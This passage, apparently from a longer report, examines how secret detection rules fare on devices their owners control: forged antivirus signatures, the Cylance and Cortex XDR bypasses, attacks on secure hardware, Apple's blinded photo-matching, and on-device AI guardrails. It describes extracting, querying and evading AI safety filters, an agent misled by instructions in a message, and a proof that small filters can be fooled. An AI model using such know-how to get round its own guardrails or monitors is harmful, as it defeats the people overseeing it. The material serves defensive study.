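Wressnegger and colleagues showed that an attacker could cause such mistakes on purpose. They copied the inferred byte patterns into harmless programs, and 68% of the patterns triggered an alarm, or 55% for the commercial scanners alone. Scanner D did best, apparently because it usually checked whether the surrounding code made sense for that malware.

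A forged match can destroy data if the scanner deletes or quarantines whatever it flags. An attacker can cause this without access to the victim's files, by sending something that the victim's computer will store. The researchers demonstrated the attack on three scanners. One removed a log of attempts to guess passwords, another quarantined or deleted a user's mailbox, and the third blocked access to a browser's cookies, so the user had to log in to websites again.

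Something similar had already happened outside the laboratory. In 2014, Microsoft Security Essentials flagged the record of Bitcoin transactions as malware and removed it, because the file contained the signature of an old virus called Stoned. Nobody established whether the signature was put there as an experiment, a prank or an attack.

Wressnegger and colleagues recommended tying signatures to particular file types and to the surrounding code, and exempting some important files from quarantine. These measures work even if the attacker knows the signature. They also suggested that applications store material from different senders separately, so that one forged message can't make someone lose the whole mailbox.

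An AI filter that blocks any text containing a certain phrase has the same weakness. Someone who knew the phrase could put it in an email to stop the recipient's assistant from summarising the message. The harm would be smaller, since the filter would block the request but leave the email in place.

### Cylance's classifier, 2019

Cylance, owned by BlackBerry, sold an antivirus product built around a neural network. Skylight Cyber, an Australian security firm, analysed the program and its model and found a strong bias in favour of one popular video game. The product often classified malicious files as harmless if they contained text from the game. SC Media attributes the bias to an exception for the game's files, which Cylance's programmers may have added to avoid false alarms.

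Skylight tested 384 malicious files. SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* reports a success rate of over 83%, while TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* quotes the researchers as saying close to 90%. Skylight published the finding on 18 July 2019 without first giving Cylance time to fix the flaw, but withheld some details, including the name of the game.

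Cylance replied that the method got past one component in certain circumstances and was not the "universal bypass" Skylight had called it. In the company's own tests, the method worked 50% of the time, which is still high for one that doesn't require rewriting the malware. Cylance removed the features that were easiest to manipulate, added checks for tampering and strengthened the model. According to SecurityWeek, the company updated its servers first and planned to update customers' computers over the following days.

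CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) dates the fix to 21 July, three days after publication. The center, which coordinates responses to software flaws, expected the fix to block the text Skylight had used and make similar attacks harder. But it thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for manipulation. It also thought the same approach would probably work on other products that rely on machine learning, and advised developers to keep signatures and ordinary rules alongside their classifiers.

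A table of weights is hard to read, but Skylight didn't need to understand all of it. Finding one generous exception was enough.

### Encrypted rules in Cortex XDR, 2025 and 2026

Palo Alto Networks encrypts the behavioural rules it ships with Cortex XDR, an endpoint detection and response (EDR) product. EDR products record what programs do on a company's computers and look for signs of an attack. Cyber Security News' *Researchers Decrypt and Exploit Encrypted Palo Alto Cortex XDR BIOC Rules* reports that InfoGuard Labs, a security research group, decrypted the whole behavioural rule set. The material for deriving the keys was in the product's own files, the same weakness that had exposed the DVD keys.

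InfoGuard found an exception, meant to prevent false alarms from legitimate software, that switched off about half of the behavioural rules. It reported its findings to Palo Alto in July 2025 and waited to publish until the company released a full fix at the end of February 2026. The decrypted rules have since become public.

Palo Alto said it had changed the encryption keys, removed informative log entries and obfuscated the text used in decryption. These measures make the rules harder to read. According to VPN Central's *Researchers decrypt Palo Alto Cortex XDR BIOC rules*, InfoGuard thought removing the broad exceptions mattered more. A malicious program could no longer escape all the rules at once, though attackers might still find narrower exceptions.

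The new protection for the rules lasted at most four months. *Accelerating EDR Evasion with LLM-Driven Analysis* (Chester, 2026), published on 29 June 2026, described how OpenAI's cybersecurity models had recovered the rules of Cortex version 9.1, which Palo Alto had recommended after the fix. These rules included thousands of signatures, more than 9,000 behavioural rules and seven trained classifiers with their thresholds. Chester confirmed samples of the signatures and behavioural rules by setting off the matching alarms. One remaining exception allowed a theft of password data that Cortex would normally have detected.

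Chester works for SpecterOps, which tests clients' defences by imitating attackers, and writes that the company has extracted every major EDR vendor's rules in the same way. Chester withholds the keys and full rule sets from the article, and reports no reply from any vendor.

Elze, of the security firm TrustedSec, had reported similar results in May. AI models mapped five commercial products, which Elze doesn't name, and people checked the results. The work took days, where it used to take skilled people weeks. Both companies sell attack simulations, so they have an interest in showing that products alone are not enough. But Chester's alarms are direct evidence that the Cortex rules were genuine, and both Chester and Elze report that the method transfers easily between vendors.

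Faster analysis also shortens the useful life of each update. If a vendor replaces its rule set every fortnight, someone who needs a month to read it is always behind, but someone who needs two days knows the current rules for most of the fortnight. Vendors can run the same models on their own products, with the added advantage of the source code. Elze objects that they still need weeks or months to test a fix and deliver it to every customer, whereas an attacker can use a discovery within days.

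### How the industry lives with exposed rules

Antivirus companies keep shipping signatures even though outsiders can recover them, partly because malware keeps changing. An attacker who has read this week's database doesn't know next week's additions, and an update can block a disguise that worked yesterday. Blackthorne and colleagues note that someone who has studied an emulator may also have to examine it again after each release.

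Many products also consult a server about files they don't recognise. Blackthorne and colleagues disconnected their test computer so that the scanners couldn't send samples to the vendors or download updates. An attacker can also test malware offline, but the victim's computer will usually be connected when the malware arrives. The vendor may then examine the file with rules that the attacker has never had.

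EDR products extend this by continually sending records of activity to a server. Chester, who read the local rules, writes that they provide only a fraction of the product's value, because the server can still detect an attack that raised no alarm on the computer.

Using several detectors makes it less important to keep each one's signatures secret. Wressnegger and colleagues found that only 5.2% of the inferred signatures fully overlapped with another vendor's, so a change that defeats one vendor's signature often leaves the others working. If three detectors each miss 20% of malicious files and their misses are unrelated, only 0.8% of malicious files get past all three. The figure will be higher when an attacker has all three products, because he can keep changing a file until none of them detects it.

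Elze therefore recommends defences that don't depend on hidden rules. A company can allow only approved programs to run, watch for unusual logins, or set up decoy accounts that no honest employee would use. Some vendors, including Elastic and HarfangLab, publish their detection rules.

### What an offline AI filter can copy

An AI filter on a phone can use overlapping detectors. Apple already combines word lists with trained guardrail models, and a classifier may still flag a request that avoids a forbidden word. Each additional check takes memory and battery power. The owner also has all the detectors on the phone and can test a request against all of them.

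Updates help an AI filter less than they help antivirus software, because an antivirus update is valuable largely for covering new malware, while the filter's list changes little between versions. Still, the phone can fetch updates whenever it connects, and a vendor can quickly close a published gap, as Cylance did.

Server lookups and remote analysis do not work offline, and even on a connected phone they would send the vendor what the owner wrote.

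A vendor can, however, copy the fixes that don't depend on secrecy. Cylance and Palo Alto both had exceptions that were probably or certainly meant to reduce false alarms, and these were more useful to an attacker than the list of what the products blocked. AI vendors are under similar pressure to reduce false alarms. Developers have complained, for example, that Apple's guardrails rejected mainstream news. An exception for anything that looks like a news report would satisfy them, but anyone who learned of it could write a forbidden request as one. A narrower exception would take longer to write and test, but would be safer once people had read it.

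## Secure hardware and matching on a server

EDR products can still work when their local rules are exposed, because a server does much of the detecting. A vendor can keep safety rules secret from a phone's owner in two ways. It can put them in a part of the processor that the phone's operating system can't inspect, or it can keep the key to the rules on a server and use cryptography to stop the server from seeing what the owner writes or photographs.

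### How a trusted execution environment works

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor meant to keep code and data secret even from the device's operating system. Phones commonly use one to protect fingerprints and payment keys.

When the phone starts, code fixed in the chip at the factory checks the digital signature of the next program before running it. That program checks the one after it, and so on. Because of this chain of trust, the protected environment runs only software that the manufacturer has approved. The chip also contains a secret from which it derives "sealed" keys, available only to that software. A file encrypted with a sealed key can't be decrypted on another phone, or on the same phone if someone has altered the software.

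Remote attestation lets a vendor check from a distance which software a chip is running. The chip uses a key that the manufacturer vouches for to sign a statement identifying the software. The vendor's server sends the rules only after verifying the statement.

A filter running inside secure hardware would take in a sentence and return "allowed" or "blocked". An owner who controlled everything else on the phone would see only these verdicts. Obfuscation can't provide this level of secrecy for every program, but here the security depends on a chip rather than a proof. The owner could still discover single forbidden words by querying the filter.

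Video services already rely on this hardware. Widevine, Google's copy protection for streaming, has several security levels. The phone decrypts and decodes the film inside the trusted execution environment at the highest level, and in ordinary software at the lowest. Services such as Netflix commonly reserve high-definition or 4K video for devices at the highest level, so less trusted devices play the film at a lower resolution. An AI vendor could similarly offer its most capable model only to phones that pass attestation. Unauthorized 4K copies of streamed films still circulate, but a film has to reach a screen, whereas a rule set never needs to leave the chip.

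A vendor that depends on secure hardware also depends on the chipmaker's plans. Ultra HD Blu-ray discs would play on a computer only if its processor had Intel's SGX, a trusted execution environment. Intel dropped SGX from its newer consumer processors around 2021, so computers with those processors had no official way to play the discs.

### The attacks of 2025

Cloud companies use trusted execution environments to assure customers that nobody else can read their data. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) reports that Nvidia, AMD and Intel promise this even if an attacker has completely taken over the core of a server's operating system.

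In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a company called Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*, an attack that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. According to The Hacker News' *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025), the equipment cost less than $1,000. Earlier estimates for such equipment were about $170,000. Two other physical attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, published a few weeks earlier, worked on an older type of memory.

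The processors did encrypt their memory, but SC Media explains that the encryption was deterministic, so the same data in the same place always has the same encrypted form. An observer can therefore recognise a value without decrypting it, and a hashed word list has a similar weakness.

The researchers extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors, including, in some cases, the attestation keys of fully updated machines. With an attestation key, an attacker can make an unprotected computer pass for a protected one. The Hacker News quotes the team as saying that this also defeated Nvidia's protection for AI workloads. Losing such a key is worse for a vendor of secret rules than losing one rule set, because whoever holds the key can request each new version and receive it in readable form. The vendor can revoke the key, but only after finding out which one leaked.

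Software-only attacks have also succeeded. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists several from 2023 and 2024, including HyperTheft, which extracted the weights of AI models.

### When the owner has physical access

SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix the weakness behind *TEE.fail*. They say physical access is outside the threat model, the set of attacks that the protection is meant to withstand. That exclusion is reasonable for a data centre, where a cloud company has locks, guards and a reputation to protect.

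On a phone, the same exclusion leaves out the man-at-the-end attacker, who has the device in his hand. He can take as long as he likes and ruin several phones trying. If every phone has the same rules, he only needs to extract them from one.

However, *TEE.fail* describes an attack on servers, whose memory modules plug into slots. A phone's memory is usually soldered on top of the processor or close to it, which makes it harder to insert a device between them, so the paper isn't evidence that anyone can read a phone's protected memory for $1,000. Secure hardware probably keeps out everyone who would only have run a program to find the key, but not the few people who have a laboratory and a reason to use it.

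Phones already run some AI in protected hardware. Apple's Face ID, which unlocks an iPhone by recognising its owner, uses a neural network in a secure part of the chip. But a language model with 3 billion parameters at four bits each takes up 1.5 gigabytes, far more memory than phones have traditionally set aside for secure software. Some newer Android phones can also run larger programs in protected virtual machines, whose memory the rest of Android can't read. Apple's text filters seem to have had no comparable protection in 2025, when a researcher decrypted them. The isolation that Google describes for Gemini Nano protects the user's text rather than the safety rules.

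A word list or a small classifier would fit in secure memory if the language model stayed outside it. This would keep the rules confidential, but the device's owner could still bypass the filter without reading it, as happened with Denuvo.

Alangari and Alharbi describe BlackMirror, a version of the shooter *Quake II* that keeps the positions of all players inside an SGX enclave. The enclave sends the graphics card only what each player should be able to see. Standard wallhacks could then reveal no hidden opponents, and the game still ran smoothly. An assistant could similarly run its whole model inside the enclave and release only replies that had passed the filter. An owner who removed the filter would then lose the model too. In principle, this is the strongest offline arrangement available, but it needs protected memory for the model as well as the rules.

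### Apple's plan to match photos

A vendor that keeps its rules on a server can have the phone send everything there for checking, but the owner loses privacy. Private set intersection can avoid this. Two parties each have a set of items, and one finds out which items are in both sets, while neither learns much else.

Apple announced a system of this kind in August 2021 to find known images of child sexual abuse among photos that people uploaded to iCloud, its online storage. *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features* (Apple, 2021) explains that child-safety organisations would supply fingerprints of the images, and Apple would not have the images themselves. Apple would use only fingerprints that at least two organisations in separate jurisdictions had submitted independently.

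The fingerprints came from NeuralHash, a perceptual hash that gives an image the same value after cropping, resizing or re-encoding. Educated Guesswork mentions Apple's example of a colour picture and its black-and-white version, which get the same value. *Outside Looking In* (2022), a report on moderating encrypted services, warns that users could test guesses against an ordinary list of such fingerprints. Apple therefore blinded the list it put on the phone, so that nobody could test guesses against it without a secret number kept by Apple.

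### What happens to one photo

*The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) sets out the mathematics, which uses points on an elliptic curve. One can add these points together or multiply them by a whole number, but nobody knows a practical way to undo the multiplication.

Apple picks a secret number α. It turns each fingerprint x on the list into a point H(x), multiplies it by α and stores the result, αH(x), in a table that comes with the phone's operating system. Empty slots in the table contain random points, which look the same as the real entries. Apple also publishes L = αG, where G is a fixed public point. Someone who has a listed image can compute x and H(x), but not αH(x), and so can't tell whether the image is in the table.

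When the owner uploads a photo with fingerprint y, the phone looks in the slot where y would be and finds some point P. It chooses two random numbers, β and γ, and computes

Q = βH(y) + γG and S = βP + γL.

The phone makes a key from S and uses it to encrypt a "safety voucher", which it uploads with the photo. The phone sends Q but not S.

If the photo is on the list, P is αH(y). S is then αβH(y) + αγG, which equals αQ, so Apple can multiply Q by its secret α, recover S and open the voucher. If the photo isn't on the list, αQ is unrelated to S, and Apple can't open the voucher.

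Small whole numbers, with remainders after division by 101, can stand in for the points. Let α = 7, G = 1 and L = 7. A listed image with H(x) = 20 has the table entry 7 × 20 = 140, which leaves 39. If the phone picks β = 3 and γ = 5 for this image, Q is 3 × 20 + 5 = 65, and S is 3 × 39 + 5 × 7 = 152, which leaves 51. Apple computes 7 × 65 = 455, which also leaves 51, and the voucher opens. For an unlisted photo with H(y) = 30 and the same slot, S is still 51 but Q is 95, and Apple gets 665, which leaves 59. (With ordinary numbers anyone could work out α from L. With elliptic curves they can't.)

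In the real system each fingerprint has two possible slots, so the phone prepares two locks for each voucher, and at most one opens. The phone goes through the same steps for every photo and never receives information about which ones matched.

### The threshold of 30

Each voucher contained a low-resolution copy of the photo, encrypted again with a key that belonged to the account, and one share of that key, so opening a single voucher would not have shown Apple the photo. The shares work like points on a curve, and recovering the key takes enough points to determine the curve. Apple expected to set the threshold at 30 matching images. Above it, Apple's server could reconstruct the account's key but could use it only on vouchers that had matched.

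The phone also sent some fake matches, so that Apple couldn't count the real ones while they were below the threshold. *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2021) gives an example in which Apple sees 95 apparent matches, 25 real and 70 fake. Apple can't open any of the pictures or tell how many of the matches are real.

| | What the phone learns | What Apple learns |
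|---|---|---|
| The list | Its approximate size | The fingerprints, but not the images |
| A photo that isn't on the list | Nothing | Nothing about its content |
| Matches up to the threshold | Nothing | Which vouchers opened, with real and fake matches mixed together |
| Matches above the threshold | Nothing | Which photos matched, with a low-resolution copy of each |

Apple set the threshold mainly because NeuralHash makes mistakes. Apple compared 100 million ordinary photos with the American list and got three false matches. For safety it assumed a much worse rate of one in a million, and promised that the chance of wrongly flagging an account would be below one in a trillion. The arithmetic is plausible. At that rate, someone with 5 million photos would have about five false matches on average, and the chance of having 30 or more would be about 1 in 35 trillion. But this calculation assumes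 the mistakes are independent, and they may not be if someone has taken many near-identical pictures. It also doesn't cover forged matches.

Without a threshold, even the three-in-100-million rate would produce about 135 false matches a day on WhatsApp, according to Scheffler and Mayer's survey *SoK* (2023), which assumes 4.5 billion harmless images daily.

### The extraction of NeuralHash

Apple announced the plan on 5 August 2021. On 18 August a developer published a copy of the NeuralHash model, which was already in released versions of Apple's software. Outsiders could now test the fingerprinting, as *Apple, CSAM Scanning, and You* describes. Some soon made pairs of visibly different images with the same fingerprint. Apple said the published version was not the final one.

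The extraction made evasion easier, because anyone with the model could alter an image at home until its fingerprint changed. It also made forged matches possible, though a forger would have needed a fingerprint that was on the list. To catch forgeries, Apple had planned to have its server check the low-resolution copies with a second, independent hash. Human reviewers would then look at the copies before reporting anyone.

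The list itself stayed hidden because its confidentiality depended only on α, which was on Apple's server, and not on NeuralHash being secret. Kerckhoffs wanted this arrangement, with a public method and a short, arbitrary secret. None of the other ways of hiding rules discussed so far achieves it on a device that the owner controls.

Apple postponed the system in September 2021. TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023) dates the cancellation to December 2022, when Apple told *Wired* that it had dropped the plan. According to Cult of Mac, the company said only that "Children can be protected without companies combing through personal data."

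Apple explained its decision more fully after Sarah Gardner of the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group, wrote to its chief executive. Gardner (2023), in *Detect CSAM in iCloud*, called it disappointing that Apple had "quietly killed" a plan that promised to remove millions of abuse images. According to IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023), Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, replied that scanning could give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit, open the way to bulk surveillance and create a desire to search encrypted messages too. These objections concern what the system could become, as nobody had broken its blinding.

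### Why a filter can't simply copy the design

Apple designed its photo-matching system to hide from the phone whether a photo had matched. Bhowmick and colleagues explain that a client who could see the result could add test items and watch whether it changed, which would make the dictionary attack possible again. A safety filter cannot hide the result, because the phone needs it to block the text.

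In the same month that it announced the iCloud plan, Apple announced a feature that warns children before they view or send sexually explicit pictures in Messages. Because the child needs the warning at once and the pictures are usually new, Apple used an ordinary classifier on the phone, with no blinded list and no report to Apple. The phone's owner could in principle extract that classifier like any other.

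Google describes a different protocol that can give the phone an answer while keeping the list on the server. Google hashes every item on the list with a secret key. The phone disguises its query with its own key, Google applies its key to the disguised query, and the phone removes the disguise. This leaves the phone with the query hashed under Google's key, without Google seeing the query or the phone seeing Google's key. The phone then fetches a small part of the hashed list, without revealing to Google which part, and checks for a match itself.

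Each guess now requires a request to the server, which can count requests even though it can't read them. If Google allowed each phone 1,000 requests a day, one person would need 200 days to try 200,000 words, but 200 people working together could do it in a day. The limit also has to be high enough for ordinary use, and someone who writes a lot will send more than 1,000 words a day.

Exact matching is a poor way to judge language anyway. A server can run a classifier on encrypted text without decrypting it, but slowly. In Scheffler and Mayer's survey, machine-learning methods typically took half a second to ten seconds and wrongly flagged roughly 1–10% of harmless content. That might be tolerable for checking a finished email, but not for suggestions that appear as someone types. A phone without a connection can't use any of these methods.

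### Who can check a blinded list

The better a vendor hides its list, the less anyone can tell what is on it. Errors in Germany's hashed list of websites were found only because somebody decoded it. Outsiders could not have decoded Apple's blinded table to find such errors.

Apple couldn't check the images either. It notes that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children is the only non-governmental organisation that may legally possess them in the United States. Apple therefore assumed in its threat model that wrong images might get into the lists it received, by mistake or under government pressure. One safeguard was to require two organisations in different jurisdictions. Another was human review, in which a reviewer who saw a political cartoon, for example, was supposed to take no action against the account.

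Apple also promised to publish a root hash, a single fingerprint of the entire encrypted list, for each version of its software. Users could compare it with the one on their phones. A vendor with such a system can't quietly send special rules to chosen people, as BattlEye seems to have done. But the root hash only shows that everyone has the same list, not what the list is for.

The table also had empty slots, and Bhowmick and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest server could fill them with additional blinded fingerprints, which would look like the random points that belong there. Decentralized Thoughts points out that the table's size limits how many could be added. A table with 1.2 million slots for a million entries could hide at most 200,000 more. Apple relied on measures outside the cryptography to prevent such additions, including an audit on its own premises. The auditor would confirm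 that the table came only from fingerprints that the organisations had in common, but would not see the source images, so an image that two organisations had both listed wrongly would pass.

*Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) proposes going further and letting a third party examine the images behind a published root hash. It says current law is an obstacle, but one that should be relatively easy to overcome. Specter, Wang and colleagues (2023), at Google, built some of the checking into their protocols for on-device blocklists. Signatures show who vouched for an entry, and further proofs show that the entry belongs to the same list everyone else has.

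### Proofs about a list that nobody can read

In *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023) designed three ways for the public to check a system like Apple's without seeing the list.

The first is a certificate that outside groups have approved the list. Anyone can verify it, and a phone could refuse a list that lacked the right approvals. The public would then have the word of several organisations, possibly ones that distrust each other, instead of a promise by Apple. People would still have to trust that the groups checked the list carefully and that no government pressured them.

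The second is a proof that a particular lawful item is not on the list. Apple could provide one using its table. For a lawful picture with fingerprint z, it could publish αH(z) and a proof that it had used the same α as in L. Anyone could then check that the point was not in either of the two slots where it would have to be. The proof would not reveal α or any entry on the list.

Such a proof could show that a famous protest photograph isn't on the list. With a blinded word list, it could have shown that a political word was absent, or the vendor would have had to explain why it wouldn't provide the proof. But the proof covers only the fingerprint somebody asked about, and an edited copy of the photograph might have a different one. Someone also has to decide which items qualify for a proof, because if users could submit anything, each refusal would suggest a match and they could work out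 what is on the list.

The third design ensures that users eventually hear about false matches. Under Apple's plan, a reviewer could have opened and cleared someone's innocent photos without that person ever finding out. Notifying users lets outsiders count these errors, but the notice comes after a reviewer has already seen the photos.

Scheffler and colleagues describe the protocols as practical, efficient and compatible with existing matching systems, and CITP's *public-verification* (2021) contains code for adding them to Apple's design. The computation required is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle. The certificate requires organisations that are willing to vouch publicly for a list and, for abuse images, legally allowed to examine its contents.

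The proofs also assume that the phone and the server run the software the vendor describes. Scheffler and colleagues separate trust in the implementation from trust in the list, and write that technology alone can't fully resolve either problem. Apple said that security researchers could check the phone's software by inspecting the code, which usually means reverse-engineering it. They could not inspect the server in the same way.

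For an AI filter, the certificate and the proof of absence may be more useful than the matching protocol they were designed for. *Laconic PSI on Authenticated Inputs and Applications* (2025) notes that the security guarantees of such protocols normally don't restrict what a dishonest party enters, and proposes matching that accepts only authenticated entries. A vendor could similarly have outsiders certify an ordinary list on a phone, and the certification would still hold if the list later leaked. A regulator could instead inspect the list in confidence, but everyone else would have to trust the regulator's account of its contents.

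## What changes when the rule is an AI model on the phone

Certificates and proofs of absence work for lists because an entry is either on a list or not. But vendors increasingly ship safety rules to phones as trained models, which have no entries to certify. A scam detector, for example, scores a conversation, and its weights contain no written rule such as "warn about callers who claim to be from the tax office".

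### Guardrails that moved onto phones in 2026

*On-Device AI Against Scams* (Geewax and de Andrés, 14 October 2026) describes a project by Google DeepMind and GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. The project uses small versions of Gemma, Google's family of open models, to detect scams in private chats without sending any data to the cloud. Siew (2026), in *Google partners Singapore government for latest AI tools to fight scams*, explains that the model has to be on the phone because cloud scanning can't examine encrypted messages, whereas the recipient's phone decrypts them anyway. GovTech and Google are training the model on local data so that it recognises people who impersonate Singapore's banks, public institutions and well-known figures. They plan to keep retraining it as scams change.

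The Thai news site posttoday (2026) describes a two-stage check. The model analyses a conversation only if an ordinary, low-power detector has first flagged a message as risky. The article gives an accuracy of 89% but does not separate missed scams from false alarms.

Suppose the model classifies 89% of scams and 89% of harmless chats correctly. If it checked 10,000 conversations, of which 100 were scams, it would give 89 correct warnings and 1,089 false ones. If the first filter passed it a batch that was half scams, 89% of its warnings would be correct. The crude first filter therefore matters as much as the model, and anyone can study it because it is also on the phone.

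posttoday writes that people in Singapore have been able to use the model since 14 October. That was the day of the announcement, and Siew's report from the same day describes a model still in development, which is more likely.

Other new guardrails monitor AI agents that operate a phone by looking at the screen and tapping. Zhang, Li and Chen (2026), in *MobileGrail*, point out that existing guards mostly run on servers, which receive every screen, including those showing payments and medical records. Their guard is small enough to run on a phone, at 1.6 to 2 billion parameters, and judges each action before the agent performs it.

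In one example, a user asks the agent to send money to a number that appears in a WhatsApp message, and the agent later selects a different recipient. The guard records what the user authorised separately from instructions that came from the screen. It may block the agent as early as the first action that doesn't follow from the user's request, and it must block the step that completes the transfer.

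The team tested the guard on 210 harmful sequences of actions, each paired with a harmless one. It stopped 76.2% of the violations, compared with 64.5% for the same underlying model with instructions alone, and the rate of premature interventions fell from 58.6% to 5.2%. On a fast phone chip, the median decision took 4.7 seconds, which would add about 42 seconds to a nine-step task. A cloud model took slightly longer, at 5.1 seconds per decision.

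Google is also moving some checks from the phone to its cloud. *Android will use Gemini to warn you about scammy messages* (Moon, 2026) reported in October on an optional scam check for Google's Messages app. According to InternetUA's *Gemini тепер розпізнаватиме шахрайські повідомлення на Android* (2026), Google's most advanced models will analyse the messages in Private AI Compute, a protected part of the cloud that Google says even it cannot see into. The smaller Gemini Nano will check links on the phone before the user taps them.

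If the protection holds, this arrangement hides the text of messages from Google and the rules for checking them from the phone's owner. It relies on secure hardware, as a protected filter on a phone would, but the hardware is in Google's data centre, where a scammer can't attach equipment to it. However, checking messages this way requires a connection.

### What the weights contain

A very simple classifier is almost as readable as a word list, because anyone who opens the file can see which words count and by how much. It might start at −3, add 2 if a message contains "urgent" and 1.5 if it contains "transfer", and convert the total t into a score with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−t)). A message with both words has a total of 0.5 and a score of 0.62. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter blocks that message but allows one with only "urgent", which scores 0.27.

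In a neural network with 2 billion weights, no single weight corresponds to a word or a reason. The vendor may well have written its policy down, but it doesn't have to put the text on the phone. Zhang and colleagues gave a large model detailed rules and many worked examples for each app, and had it judge thousands of actions. They then trained the small guard on those judgements, using a much shorter prompt without the app-specific rules. Someone who extracts the guard gets the short prompt and the weights, but can't recover the wording of the longer rules from them.

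Some policy choices exist only as numbers used in training. During the final stage, the guard earned 2 points for blocking the step that completes a violation and lost 2 for missing it. It earned 1 point for allowing an action that gave no cause for concern and lost 1 for blocking it. If a step has probability p of completing a violation and is otherwise harmless, blocking earns 3p − 1 points on average and allowing earns 1 − 3p, so blocking is better when p exceeds one third. (This leaves out a separate reward for labelling the action safe or unsafe, and the steps before a violation at which the guard may either block or allow.) A user would probably want to know that the guard's designers considered a missed violation twice as bad as a needless interruption, but nobody could look this up in the weights.

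A model's weights don't reveal the vendor's reasons, but people can still learn how the filter behaves by guessing which concepts it covers and testing those guesses. Researchers did this with the filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

### Tests without a bill, a log or a ban

People can learn a good deal about a guardrail just by querying it, even when it runs on a server. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) approximated the guardrails of three commercial chatbots this way, with a rule-matching rate above 0.92, for less than $85 in fees.

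As with an obfuscated filter, someone who has the guardrail on their own phone can test it without paying fees, having their queries logged or risking an account ban. At 4.7 seconds per decision, they could test about 18,000 actions a day on one phone, and many more by copying the weights to a faster computer. This also helps auditors, who can run thousands of sentences through a filter they suspect of treating one dialect more harshly than another, without asking the vendor's permission.

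Researchers have studied on-device classifiers for at least a decade. In 2016, researchers recovered much of the phishing filter that Google shipped in Chrome and showed that phishing pages could evade it. In 2025, researchers extracted the image classifier from SafetyCore, an Android service that detects sensitive pictures, and bypassed its detection.

### Shared rules and slow repairs

A vendor that uses the same classifier on phones and servers exposes the server's rules along with the phone's. A person can test inputs on the phone, where nobody is watching, and then send the server one that has already passed. Cylance's 2019 flaw affected both its servers and its customers' computers, so the company had to repair both.

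Using two different models reduces this risk but may not remove it. A small model trained on a large one's judgements is likely to miss some of the same things. If the vendor also uses the large model to protect its servers, the small one gives attackers a free but imperfect imitation of it. Google Messages avoids much of this problem by checking links on the phone and conversations in the cloud.

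A vendor can repair a filter on its server for everyone at once. To repair a filter on phones, it has to test the change on many devices and wait for owners to install the update, and some older phones no longer receive updates. Apple learned in October 2025 that researchers could evade its on-device filters. According to SecurityWeek's *Apple Intelligence AI Guardrails Bypassed in New Attack*, the protections came with version 26.4 of its iPhone and Mac software, which it released in March 2026. The repair took about five months, compared with three days for Cylance. Apple may have needed longer because a change to a language filter can easily block harmless text, and developers were already complaining that the filters did this.

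A separate guard can shorten the delay. Zhang and colleagues note that a vendor can introduce a new policy by updating the guard, without retraining the agent it monitors. A vendor could also deliver the guard separately from the operating system. Apple's "overrides list" has a similar use, since a list of terms is quicker to change than a model.

### Whether a small filter can judge a larger model

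A phone's limited memory and battery push vendors towards filters that are smaller than the models they guard. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that such a filter can fail even if nobody ever reads it.

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make and slow to solve. In the version Rivest and colleagues proposed in 1996, the solver has to square a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by the product of two large primes. As far as anyone knows, more processors don't help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can use them to get the answer much faster.

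For example, squaring 2 ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time, gives 16. This is equivalent to raising 2 to the power 1,024 and taking the remainder at the end. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can divide 1,024 by 6 × 10, keep the remainder of 4, and compute 2⁴ = 16 directly. With primes hundreds of digits long and millions of squarings, this shortcut saves an enormous amount of time.

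Ball and colleagues use such a puzzle to hide a harmful request from the filter. They show that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a source of harmful prompts and a model that responds to them, such that no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. A slower filter could also solve the puzzle, but the vendor might as well use such a filter as the model.

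The result depends on several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.
- The filter runs much faster than the model and has no access to the model's weights when it judges a prompt.
- The innocent prompts are varied. An app that offers a fixed menu of prompts, as Apple suggests, falls outside the theorem.
- The model is one that the researchers constructed for the proof, and they acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived.

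The last assumption limits the result most. The theorem proves that some model defeats every fast filter, but not that Apple's or Google's does. Ball and colleagues reply that weaknesses which looked artificial have later caused real losses, such as the theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network in 2016. That is a fair warning, but it doesn't show how often a phone's filter will fail. Apple and Google also build both the model and the filter, so they can train the model itself to refuse, which is the kind of remedy Ball and colleagues favour.

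A second theorem covers filters that check the output, including ones that run longer than the model, but it assumes that neither the filter nor the model can work out whether an answer is harmful. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that this leaves out cases in which harmfulness is computable. A guard on an agent often deals with such cases. For example, it can detect a payment to the wrong person just by comparing the recipient with the one the user named.

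The *MobileGrail* results suggest that a small guard with a narrow task can be useful. When it monitored an agent with 27 billion parameters, more than ten times its own size, fully successful attacks fell from 13 to 3 in 110 tasks. The agent also completed 58 tasks instead of 48. But the guard missed about 50 of the 210 violations in the other test, even though those attackers had not studied it in advance.

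### Who wants to defeat the rule

Whether an exposed model matters depends heavily on who gains by getting past it.

| Rule | Who wants to defeat it | Whether secrecy helps | Whether that person could run another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur on pictures that someone receives | The sender | A little, because he can't check in advance which pictures pass | No, the recipient's phone does the checking |
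| Scam warning | The scammer | Yes, until he gets a copy to test | No, the victim's phone does the checking |
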